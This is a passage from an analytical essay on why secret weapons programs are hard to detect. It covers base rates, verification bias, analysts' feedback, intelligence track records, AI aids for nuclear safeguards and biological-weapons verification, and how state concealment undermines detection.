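Historians and governments have counted weapons programs, but their counts don't directly supply the missing base rate. The nuclear count is the most thorough. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s, including 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. About 9% of today's states have therefore had a program at some point, but most of those programs ended long ago, so the share that have a secret one now must be much smaller.

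Even this count varies. Another summary of the same paper by Bleek gives 16 launched programs instead of 17, and the paper notes where other scholars date or classify a case differently. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, counts at least eight states that acquired and tested nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2006. Adding South Africa, which dismantled its small arsenal, and Israel, which scholars widely consider nuclear-armed, would make ten.

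Biological programs are harder to count. Carus (2017), in *A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)*, concludes that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had one. He finds no active programs in 1920 and possibly as many as eight in 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says only that at least 12 countries have had programs. The two figures are compatible, because "at least 12" leaves room for the doubtful cases Carus includes, but Carus's is nearly twice as large. He notes that even intelligence organizations struggle to collect information on the subject.

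For chemical weapons, the nearest equivalent is what states have declared to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons. Eight states have declared stockpiles, and 14 have declared production facilities. These figures depend on the states' honesty. Syria declared a stockpile in 2013, and inspectors kept finding gaps in its account for years.

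Government assessments are more current but less certain. A presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, said that there was no public reporting of a large biological program anywhere, and that the United States could not confirm that some past programs had ended. The State Department's 2024 report on compliance with arms control agreements assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programs. Neither assessment can establish whether a program exists the way a biopsy can establish whether a patient has cancer. A count made in late 2002 would have included Iraq because of an American intelligence estimate that turned out to be wrong. An analyst who takes her base rate from such counts is therefore relying partly on earlier judgments by other analysts, which may be mistaken.

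Even an exact count of states with secret programs would not give the prevalence of targets among images or documents, which also depends on how many sites each program has, how often a site shows anything unusual, and which sites analysts choose to photograph. Suppose two secret programs have five sites each, and each site produces four revealing images a year, so that 40 of the 100,000 images a service examines contain a target. If each of those three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true total could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 1,080. At MASAI's accuracy, the share of flags that are correct would then range from less than 0.1% to 37%.

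### What an analyst expects instead

An analyst still has some sense of how likely a target is when she opens an image, and much of it probably comes from the images she has just seen. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people adjust to how often targets appear in what they are shown, whatever the rate in the world. What an analyst sees depends on what her service collects. If it orders more images of harmless industrial zones, she will expect fewer targets, even though no state has abandoned a program.

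In *Human Factors in Security*, Speed, Woo and colleagues at Sandia tested this with targets nearly as rare as those in security work. They were interested in guards who watch alarms at protected sites. *Characterizing Human Performance*, a later presentation by Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), lists treaty verification inspectors among the people with the same problem. Student interns in the first study had up to seven seconds to look for a perfect T among imperfect ones in each of 1,000 pictures. Depending on the group, 500, 100, 10 or only one of the pictures contained a perfect T, and the last picture always did.

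*Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 58 people. Only one of the 14 people whose single target came last found it. This fits the prevalence effect, but the other groups' results make it hard to interpret. Nobody in the group with a target in every tenth picture found the last target either, and the researchers could not explain why. Even the group with targets in half its pictures detected only about half of the targets. People in every group tended to answer "no target" and raised few false alarms, so the task may have been very hard, and after two hours they were probably tired. One success among 14 people is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about a third.

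The team then built a more realistic version, in which people watched video of 1,000 alarms at a simulated facility and decided whether an animal, the weather or an attacker had set off each one. The researchers had hoped to recruit security professionals but could only get volunteers from Sandia's general staff. Twelve people took part, and the attackers were too easy to spot. Participants' willingness to report an attack still shifted with prevalence as the researchers expected. This work does not yet establish a miss rate for trained guards at a prevalence of one target in 1,000, let alone one for analysts.

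Speed and colleagues nevertheless think that requiring guards to clear every alarm may harm detection as false alarms multiply, because the guards learn to expect to find nothing. This conflicts with the advice to accept more false alarms. Their evidence is thin, but a study of another kind of search gives their view some support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarizes an experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the emails became rarer.

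Knowledge of the particular case is a better guide to what to expect than the queue. The same paper on intrusion detection describes an experiment by Noam Ben-Asher and Cleotilde Gonzalez in which people judged alarms from a simulated computer network. General expertise in security helped, but knowledge of the specific network improved their decisions more. Similarly, an analyst who knows what a country's chemical industry normally buys could judge an odd purchase without knowing how many secret programs exist worldwide. Cazares suggests that managers use historical data or intelligence tips to estimate roughly whether prevalence is likely to be very low.

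After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other nations had the potential and incentives to acquire nuclear weapons, according to an article republished by Bunk, a website about American history. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did. The CIA had not forecast that all ten would, and diplomacy may have stopped some. But an analyst in 1975 who treated the ten as likely proliferators would have given too much weight to ambiguous signs from most of them.

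### Data mining for terrorists

American officials had a version of this argument after the attacks of September 2001, when agencies considered searching large databases for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that it would not work. They pointed out that a company can learn what fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks are few and each one is different. The same is true of weapons programs. Bleek found only 17 nuclear ones in about 80 years.

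Their other objection was that false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects 99% of cases but wrongly reports the disease in 1% of healthy people. Testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 of the 300,000 who are ill, but it would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Shops accept worse odds because a wasted advertisement costs about a dollar, while a wrongful investigation does far more harm through lost time and liberty. Jonas and Harper preferred to start from a known suspect and follow his connections. The government suspected two of the hijackers before the attacks, and one of them was in the San Diego telephone directory.

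Kim Taipale, who ran a research organization on technology and security, replied to them in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that even a very accurate test for something extremely rare will produce mostly false alarms, but objected to the assumption that an agency would run one test on one database and treat everybody it flagged as a suspect. Software could rank people instead of dividing them into guilty and innocent, and investigators could apply more demanding checks to fewer people at each stage. He also disputed the claim that there were no examples to learn from, because attacks are rare but the activities that prepare for them, such as front businesses, money transfers and weapons purchases, are more common. The same holds for weapons programs, since customs officers catch illegal exports of sensitive equipment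 much more often than anybody discovers a new program.

Taipale's case for several stages has some support, but mostly from research models. He cites one that greatly reduced false alarms and missed almost no terrorists, partly because terrorists are linked to each other, so finding one leads back to others that an earlier stage missed. He acknowledges that real systems need more research. He also quotes Jonas himself, who had written some months earlier that data mining "can be quite useful for triaging" when a government has too many people to investigate.

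An example that Jonas and Harper used against data mining shows the difference between ranking people and identifying suspects. After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, searched for people in America with characteristics that he thought suggested ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people contained five of the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper say that the list was more than 99% wrong, which is true of it as a list of suspects. But it was remarkable as a ranking, since a random list of 1,200 Americans would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of including even one hijacker. However, Asher made the list when he already knew who the hijackers were and how they had worked, so it is weak evidence of how well he would have done before the attacks.

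### Ranking without a base rate

Images can be ranked without knowing the base rate, because the prior odds multiply every image's likelihood ratio by the same number. An image with a ratio of 200 is more likely to show a target than one with a ratio of 50, whether there are 10 targets or 1,000. A team that has time to examine 500 images a week should examine the top 500, so its capacity sets the threshold and it doesn't have to estimate the base rate.

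Ranking by likelihood ratio works only when the prior odds are the same for every item. Suppose analysts expect one suspicious purchase in 1,000 in one country and one in 100,000 in another. A purchase with a likelihood ratio of 50 in the first country has odds of about 1 to 20 of being suspicious, and a purchase with a ratio of 1,000 in the second has odds of about 1 to 100. A single worldwide ranking would wrongly put the second purchase above the first. To correct this, the service has to judge how much more it suspects one country than the other, which the aid cannot detect.

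A ranking also doesn't settle how many analysts to hire or what it means when a week's 500 images contain nothing. To help decide how many analysts to hire, a service can calculate how common targets would have to be for a flag to be worth following. With a likelihood ratio of 54 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 19 targets in 100,000 items, so a flag is worth following if there are 100 targets but not if there are 10. If a miss is 5,000 times as bad, the threshold falls below one target in 100,000, and the flag is worth following in either case. Uncertainty about the base rate therefore matters less when a false alarm does little harm, as when analysts respond to a flag by ordering another image. It matters most for accusing a government. If a false accusation were as bad as a miss, a single flag would justify an accusation only if nearly 2% or more of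 items were targets.

A service could also measure the prevalence in its own queue by thoroughly checking a random sample of flags. In a sample of 200, analysts would find about ten real targets if the 100,000 images contained 100, and about one if they contained 10. A few months of this work could settle the prevalence, which cannot be determined by counting states. Someone would have to find out what each flagged building really was, as a pathologist does with a biopsy.

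## Missing ground truth and feedback

Ground truth is independent knowledge of whether a target was present. A service would gain some by finding out what a flagged building really was. The table lists the ways screening programmes and airports obtain ground truth, with the nearest equivalents in weapons work.

| Source of the answer | What it reveals | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy after a recall | Whether the woman has cancer | Days or weeks later |
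| Interval cancer | A cancer that screening did not detect | Up to two years later |
| Search of a stopped bag | Whether the bag contains a weapon | Within minutes |
| Covert test, in which an official carries a mock weapon through the checkpoint | Whether the officers missed it | The same day |
| Inspection of a flagged site | Whether the site belongs to a weapons program | Months or years later, if the state lets inspectors in |
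| A program that comes to light some other way | Signs that analysts overlooked | Years or decades later, if ever |

Except in covert tests, answers about flagged items arrive much sooner than answers about missed ones. They also don't always reach the person who made the decision. Unless the screening programme tells her, a radiologist may never learn that a woman she cleared was found to have cancer a year later. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about the diseases they fail to detect. But the answers about patients exist, and researchers can collect them, as MASAI's investigators did with interval cancers.

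Covert tests can reveal failures that go unnoticed in daily work. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Officers were stopping thousands of real guns a year at the time, but nobody could have calculated the miss rate from the guns they found.

### When experience teaches

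Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied intuition, called a learning environment "kind" if people get plentiful and accurate feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and he was usually right because he was spreading the disease. In a 2015 paper, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer argued more generally that experience misleads people when the cases they learn from differ systematically from the cases they will have to judge.

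In 2009, Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion from opposite starting points. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right, and Kahneman had studied people who were much more confident than accurate. They agreed that intuition becomes trustworthy when the signs a person relies on have a stable relationship with the outcome and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

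A nuclear analyst's work partly meets the condition about stable signs. Physics limits what an enrichment plant or a reactor can look like, so some signs mean the same thing in every country. The meaning of others, such as the purchase of vacuum pumps, depends on what else a country's industry makes.

Feedback is a bigger problem. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year and recalls 2% of the women learns the outcomes of about 200 cases a year, mostly within weeks. If an analyst judges 500 flagged buildings a year and her service eventually establishes the purpose of ten of them, she would need 20 years to learn as many outcomes as the radiologist learns in one. The ten would also be a poor sample, since a service investigates the buildings that worry it most, so her learning environment would be wicked by Hogarth's definition even if every answer she got were correct.

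This is truer of some of an analyst's tasks than others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who put photo interpreters among the professions whose experts perform well and intelligence analysts among those whose experts perform poorly. Comparing whole professions is crude, but the contrast fits the two conditions. Someone who identifies an aircraft in a blurred photograph can often check the identification against a sharper one, while someone who judges a government's intentions may never find out whether she was right.

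A lack of feedback might protect analysts in one respect, since participants shifted less towards a stricter criterion for rare targets in experiments that gave no feedback. But without feedback, analysts also have little chance to learn which signs to ignore.

### What inspections of flagged sites leave out

Suppose an aid flags 20 of 1,000 sites. Inspectors visit all 20 and confirm weapons work at five. The positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is 25%, whatever the other 980 sites contain. Sensitivity is 5 / (5 + u), where u is the number of those 980 sites with weapons work.

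| Targets among the 980 unflagged sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 98.5% |
| 5 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 98.5% |
| 10 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 98.5% |

The service would see the same 20 inspection reports in all three cases. It could estimate specificity quite well, because 15 false alarms among almost 1,000 harmless sites come to about 1.5% in each case. But it could not tell an aid that finds every target from one that misses two-thirds of them. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs in studies of diagnostic tests when doctors biopsy only the patients who test positive.

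One remedy is to inspect a random sample of unflagged sites. If ten of the 980 contain a target, inspectors who visit 100 of them have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. They would have to visit about 250 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they found none, the service could conclude only that fewer than ten targets probably remain, so the aid's sensitivity is probably at least 36%. To show with the same confidence that the aid finds at least 80% of targets, inspectors would have to visit about 760 of the 980 sites and find nothing. No government would welcome inspectors at hundreds of sites that nobody suspects. Experts could instead examine a random sample of unflagged images at length. This would be much cheaper but would show only whether the aid missed visible signs.

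Doctors review interval cancers by going back to the earlier mammogram and looking for signs that the readers missed, and a service could also review known weapons programs this way. Argentina began work on a secret uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and its president announced the plant in November 1983. A service with pictures of the area from those five years could run its current aid on them to see whether, and how early, the aid flags the site. Only a handful of programs would be available for this test, and they would tend to be the ones that states hid less well, so the aid would probably perform better on them than on programs that nobody has found.

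Verification bias gets worse if developers retrain the aid on the inspection results. Suppose the aid looks for large halls, and all five confirmed sites are large halls. Developers add the five to the training data as targets and treat the 980 uninspected sites as harmless, because nobody found anything there. If ten of those sites are small workshops that make weapons parts, the next version will learn to treat small workshops as harmless. Its positive predictive value may still rise, which would make the retraining look successful.

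Analysts may adapt in the same direction. An analyst whose service inspects only flagged sites learns about 15 wasted inspections but never about the targets she missed. That feedback gives her good reason to flag fewer sites, which would be a mistake if ten targets remain undetected.

### How often nuclear assessments were right

Some facts about nuclear programs eventually become known. Alexander Bollfrass, who studies nuclear proliferation, used them to compare how accurately American, British, West German, and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. He spent several years in government archives and requested the declassification of more documents.

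In 2018 Bollfrass summarized the results for the political science website Good Authority. British and American estimates were correct "well over 90 percent of the time", while those from continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards the American overestimate of Iraq in 2003 as a major exception. He thinks intelligence has a worse reputation than it deserves because inquiries and journalists examine failures and pass over routine successes.

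The score of 90% can hide poor sensitivity if most of the cases were easy negatives, just as a radiologist who passed every woman could be right 99% of the time and miss every cancer. Suppose American analysts made 1,000 estimates and 940 were correct. If the ten-to-one ratio applied to the 60 errors, about 55 would be underestimates and five overestimates. If 800 of the 1,000 estimates concerned countries that plainly had no weapons program, all 55 underestimates would fall among the other 200, and the analysts would have underrated more than a quarter of the cases that mattered. These proportions are invented, and Bollfrass's summary does not divide the estimates into easy and hard ones.

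Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, explains his method in more detail. It covers American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. He included only documents that an organization, rather than an individual, had written for internal use and that gave top decision-makers a complete analysis of how close a country was to nuclear weapons. This excluded public statements, which policy might have influenced, and the great majority of ordinary intelligence reports. He then judged each assessment against what scholars now know about the country's program. Some of these judgments were difficult.

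| Assessment | What happened |
|---|---|
| United States, October 1964: India will more likely than not decide within a few years to develop nuclear weapons, and could have about a dozen by 1970 | India tested a device in 1974 and could probably deliver weapons from about 1990 |
| Britain, July 1965: India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to | India formally restarted work on a device in 1972 and tested it in May 1974 |
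| Britain, 1969: India will not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years | India's test came five years and four months later |
| Britain, May 1979: Argentina is nearing the ability to make nuclear weapons, but there is no evidence that its government intends to | Argentina was secretly building the plant at Pilcaniyeu, but probably not for weapons |

The British forecast of 1969 was literally correct but did not prepare ministers for what was coming. The forecast of 1965 depended on a decision that India had not yet made, so events could not have refuted it for years. West Germany's intelligence service reported on India with so little analysis that, as Bollfrass remarks, it had few opportunities to be wrong, and it would score well if a researcher counted only clear errors.

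Some scholars believe that Argentina was trying to get the bomb until American pressure stopped it. Bollfrass thinks that nationalism and resentment of American policy explain its behaviour better. Even after 40 years and the opening of many archives, part of the ground truth is still more disputed than a biopsy result usually is.

Bollfrass found that the assessments usually described a country's current capabilities accurately but were much less accurate about its intentions. More raw intelligence about intentions did not reliably make them clearer. One reason he gave in Good Authority is that a country's own leaders may not know whether they want nuclear weapons. An aid that brings analysts more documents may therefore do little to improve judgments of intent.

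India's nuclear test shows how analysts react to one of their rare pieces of feedback. American, British and West German analysts had assumed that India would not break its agreements by using foreign-supplied technology for an explosion. It did, and American and British intelligence gave no warning. An American inquiry found that a few reports had pointed to the test, but analysts paid them little attention and collectors assumed that somebody else was responsible for following them up. An aid that ranked documents might have helped. After the test, the services made the opposite mistake and portrayed India as more eager for weapons than it was. Bollfrass attributes this partly to fears of an arms race and partly to analysts compensating for the surprise. The miss therefore changed their criterion without making them better at telling which countries were building weapons.

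According to Bollfrass's article, a 2014 study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, *Misestimation: Explaining US Failures to Predict Nuclear Weapons Programs*, found that American intelligence tended to overestimate such programs, with some underestimates in between. This seems to contradict Bollfrass's own finding that underestimates were ten times as common, although both studies include American assessments.

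Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from what each one counts. Montgomery and Mount were interested in failures of prediction. Judged as a prediction, the American estimate of October 1964 was an overestimate, wrong by about two decades. A study that also scores statements about a country's current capabilities will count many more correct answers. The choice of countries and years matters too. British analysts overestimated India's technical progress in 1965 and underestimated its willingness to test in 1969, so they would look alarmist in a study that stopped in 1966 and complacent in one that began in 1969. The score also depends on whether a researcher treats a vague warning as right, wrong or impossible to judge.

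Neither study can count programs that nobody has discovered, a problem similar to the one inspectors have with unflagged sites. Historians also depend on what governments release. The German government, for example, has not released a study of nuclear energy in India that West Germany's intelligence service wrote in July 1972, less than two years before India's test. Still, Bollfrass's work shows that judgments about states can be checked against ground truth for many nuclear programs, though the evidence usually arrives decades late and is much better for capabilities than for intentions. It can be used to score an institution's past work, but it comes too late to train an analyst.

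### Tasks that have an answer

Some of the work does have answers that a service could use today. The best example is footage from cameras inside declared nuclear facilities. Reviewers look for events such as the movement of a spent fuel container, which they can label correctly without knowing the state's intentions. A reviewer who doubts what the software marked can check the footage frame by frame and compare it with what the operator has declared.

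Even in safeguards surveillance, labelled examples are scarce. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that no existing models recognize the relevant objects, that objects and activities differ greatly between facilities, and that labelling takes a long time. Their software therefore trains a separate small classifier for each camera and each area of interest, on top of a general vision model. It prompts the reviewer to label the images that would help it most, then applies those labels to similar images. The team, which includes IAEA and European Commission staff, tested it in a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates. A classifier for one camera can work with few examples because the background never changes, but for the same reason it would probably not work in another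 building without new labels.

Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, took another approach in *FatCat*. They used models trained on both images and text, so that a reviewer can search footage by typing a description. They tried their tools on images from a training exercise, processing them overnight and showing the participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text searches, but their approval does not show how many events the tools missed. An exercise is a good place to find out, because the organizers can stage events and keep a list of them.

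Experts comparing satellite images from two dates can usually agree whether a new building has appeared, so a service can measure how well its aid detects new buildings. It is harder to measure how well the aid tells a factory from an enrichment plant.

Developers who lack real examples can make artificial ones. The IAEA workshop of January 2025 suggested that the agency experiment with synthetic data to enlarge its training sets and check whether the result works in real conditions. This is straightforward for a container of spent fuel, because the developer has its exact dimensions and can place a computer model of it in pictures of a storage hall from any angle and in any light. For a secret weapons plant, the developer has to guess what the plant looks like, and the aid will be trained on that guess. Synthetic pictures of centrifuge halls would not have helped Western analysts before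 the Gulf War of 1991, when they did not recognize that Iraq was enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

A test on synthetic images has the same weakness. If an aid finds 95% of artificial enrichment plants, that shows only that it can find plants like those its developers imagined. The test is useful mainly when the aid does poorly, since an aid that misses the plants its developers imagined is unlikely to do better with plants they did not imagine.

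The workshop recommended internal benchmarks for satellite imagery, but these, like the synthetic data, are only an idea for action, and the report does not commit the agency to either. A benchmark of real sites would have to be small and could include only sites that somebody had already found. If an aid found 27 of 30 known plants, its sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 98%. Adding 20 more pictures of each plant would barely narrow the interval, because the aid would still have been tested on only 30 plants.

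The conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for human intuition also apply to algorithms. They also listed what a statistical formula needs before it can replace judgment, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Footage from one camera in one storage hall comes close to meeting all three requirements. Secret weapons programs meet none of them well, so software meant to make up for analysts' poor feedback would have to learn without the answers that analysts also lack.

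### Artificial intelligence and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are the hardest case. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, has no inspectors and no agreed way to verify that its members comply. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

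The White House published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a blog about chemical and biological disarmament, describes what followed. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. He suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. An NGO representative asked how anyone could ensure that AI-assisted verification works, and the speakers avoided the question. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), had listed "What exactly is AI?" as the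 first topic. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, also noted that many aspects of the proposal remained unresolved.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that specialists' views of the proposal range from strong scepticism to enthusiasm, but that nobody expects AI to close the gap in the treaty alone. Some think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel still sees a political opening, since the United States had resisted verification for decades and Russia called the proposal "brilliant". He advises diplomats to use the attention for more modest aims, such as sharing American AI tools with poorer countries.

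Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* contains the most concrete suggestion. Software would compare states' annual reports with public data and flag anomalies, such as a sudden change in purchases or a laboratory that stops publishing. Human analysts would review each flag, and states could then ask each other for clarification. The main obstacle is data, since 74 of the 113 states that submitted reports in 2025 kept theirs restricted. Software trained on public reports could use only the other 39, so it might flag open countries too often and miss secretive ones. A state with a secret program can restrict its report, leave the program out, or submit no report.

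Governments could ease the shortage of data by sharing more of it, but the shortage of confirmed answers is more serious. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory has broken the rules can depend on why its staff did the work. Uranium enriched to weapons grade would be strong evidence of a violation, but an inspector would expect to find anthrax in a vaccine laboratory. Staff can also clean a laboratory quickly, as Georgetown Security Studies Review points out. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and scientists published detailed evidence in 1994. If the cause of dozens of deaths can take 13 years to establish, an aid that flags a change in a laboratory's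 purchases is unlikely to get prompt feedback on whether it was right.

Bollfrass found that intelligence assessments of nuclear programs tended to be better where the IAEA inspected more strictly, and worse where a country also produced nuclear energy. Biology has no inspectorate, and almost every relevant facility has a civilian use. The high score of American and British analysts on nuclear programs is therefore weak evidence of how well they, or an aid, would do with biological ones.

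Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year pilot that would analyse only reports and public data. It would judge the pilot by whether reports became more complete, how many requests for clarification states made and resolved, how many states took part, and what users thought. These are reasonable measures of whether the system helps diplomacy, but they would not count missed programs, and a request resolved by a false explanation would count the same as one resolved by a true explanation. The pilot could also test the system against known answers by hiding invented cases among the data, although those cases would again reflect what their designers imagined.

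Of the items on the American list, screening orders for synthetic DNA comes closest to having known correct answers. A company can test its software on sequences from known pathogens and toxins and count how many it catches. It can also withhold some of them from the training data to see whether the software catches unfamiliar ones. But these tests would show only whether the software recognizes dangerous sequences, not whether it can identify a weapons maker, who might order the same sequence as a vaccine developer.

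Diplomats have moved slowly since the speech. Treaty members have spent four years in a working group on strengthening the convention. When its ninth session opened in August 2026, the only working paper submitted came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the first day, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the week, delegates had provisionally agreed on almost all the points that future talks on verification might cover. But an Italian ambassador warned that the process "risks imploding" if delegates do not finish in December.

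*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports that controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology remain deeply contested. The last session of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group is due on 7 to 11 December 2026, and a conference in 2027 will consider the group's report. Even if the delegates succeed, they will only have agreed on what to discuss about verification, and the treaty will still have nobody who can check whether a flag was right.

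## Concealment and false evidence by states

Weapons analysts, unlike radiologists, have an opponent who wants them to be wrong, whereas tumours do not adapt to detection methods. A smuggler can study a checkpoint before packing, but the attempt ends once the bag has gone through, and an officer who doubts the bag can open it. A state, by contrast, can keep adapting for decades. It may know roughly how other countries watch it, and a diplomatic protest can reveal what they have seen.

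A state that hides true evidence (denial) mainly reduces what an analyst can learn when the aid flags nothing, while a state that supplies false evidence (deception) mainly reduces what she can learn from a flag.

### What a clear result is worth

The earlier calculations used the likelihood ratio of a flag. A clear result, in which the aid and its user find nothing, has one too:

likelihood ratio of a clear result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

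Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for MASAI, so a clear result is about one fifth as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it (0.195 / 0.985 ≈ 0.2). If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, a clear result lowers a woman's chance of having it to about 1.6 in 1,000, which gives her good reason to feel reassured.

If a state hides its work well enough to cut sensitivity to 10% while specificity stays the same, the ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.985, or about 0.9. The table shows how one clear result changes an analyst's estimate if she starts with a 20% probability that a site belongs to a weapons program.

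| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a clear result | Her estimate after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 19% |

In the last row, where sensitivity is 10%, she learns almost nothing from a clear result. She would need about 18 independent clear results to get as much reassurance as one gives at 80.5% sensitivity. Eighteen images of the same site would not be independent, because whatever hid the work in one would probably hide it in the others.

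Concealment weakens a flag less than it weakens a clear result. At 10% sensitivity, a flag's likelihood ratio falls from 54 to about 7, which still makes the site worth a second look. False evidence can remove this remaining value. If a state also made 10% of its harmless sites look suspicious enough to flag, a flag would be as likely at a harmless site as at a weapons site, and its likelihood ratio would be 1. Specificity would then be 90%, so the ratio of a clear result would also be 1, and the analyst could ignore the aid.

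Under the formula, a clear result has a likelihood ratio above 1, and so should raise suspicion, only if the aid flags real targets less often than harmless items. At MASAI's specificity, that means a sensitivity below 1.5%. An analyst who believes that a state hides things well should therefore hardly change her mind when she finds nothing, and should almost never become more suspicious.

### An aid's record against an opponent who learns

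Measured accuracy predicts future accuracy only while the targets stay the same. Suppose a service tests its aid on known sites, finds a sensitivity of 80.5%, and then runs it on 100,000 images a year, of which 100 show a target. The aid produces about 1,579 flags a year. If the states concerned then improve their concealment and sensitivity drops to 10%, it produces about 1,509. If they instead give up nine tenths of their weapons work and hide nothing, it produces about 1,508. The service can't distinguish successful concealment from disarmament by counting flags, and checking a sample of them would hardly help, since fewer than 1% would be correct in either case.

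The targets the aid misses are also likely to be the more serious ones. Suppose that states have hidden 50 of the 100 targets and left the other 50 in plain view. The aid flags 40 of the visible targets and five of the hidden ones, so 45 of the 55 it misses are hidden. A state has most reason to hide the sites whose discovery would damage it most, so the hidden half probably includes most of the serious cases. Mammography has a milder version of this problem, since interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. But their aggressiveness is biological, and they don't become harder to see when a hospital buys better software, as weapons sites may when states respond to better detection.

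Concealment also makes reliance on the aid more dangerous. Participants in Sandia's experiments often found fewer than half of the targets that the aid had left unmarked. When the aid caught most targets, they still missed few overall. When a state hides its work, most targets are in the images the aid leaves unmarked. Analysts search those images least carefully, and they get no feedback showing that they should search harder.

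### Iraq in 1990 and in 2002

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated them before the 2003 invasion. The fullest account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), a chapter in the report of an inquiry that President George W. Bush ordered into the second failure.

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American analysts judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program. They treated a clear result as though their sensitivity were high. After the war they learned that Iraq had pursued a wide range of enrichment technologies and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. Kenneth Pollack, who began his career at the CIA as a military analyst, recalls seeing this mistake made in *Spies, Lies,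 and Weapons*.

The discovery affected analysts' judgments for the next decade. By 1994 they agreed that Iraq was determined to restart its nuclear program and would put great effort into hiding it. In 1997 they still had no firm evidence of a restart, but they noted that six years had passed since the war and that they could not be sure whether Iraq had already begun.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the agencies also judged that it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. American forces occupied Iraq the next year, searched it, and found no revived nuclear program, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical stockpile. Iraq had destroyed its stocks after the 1991 war, and only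 a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions.

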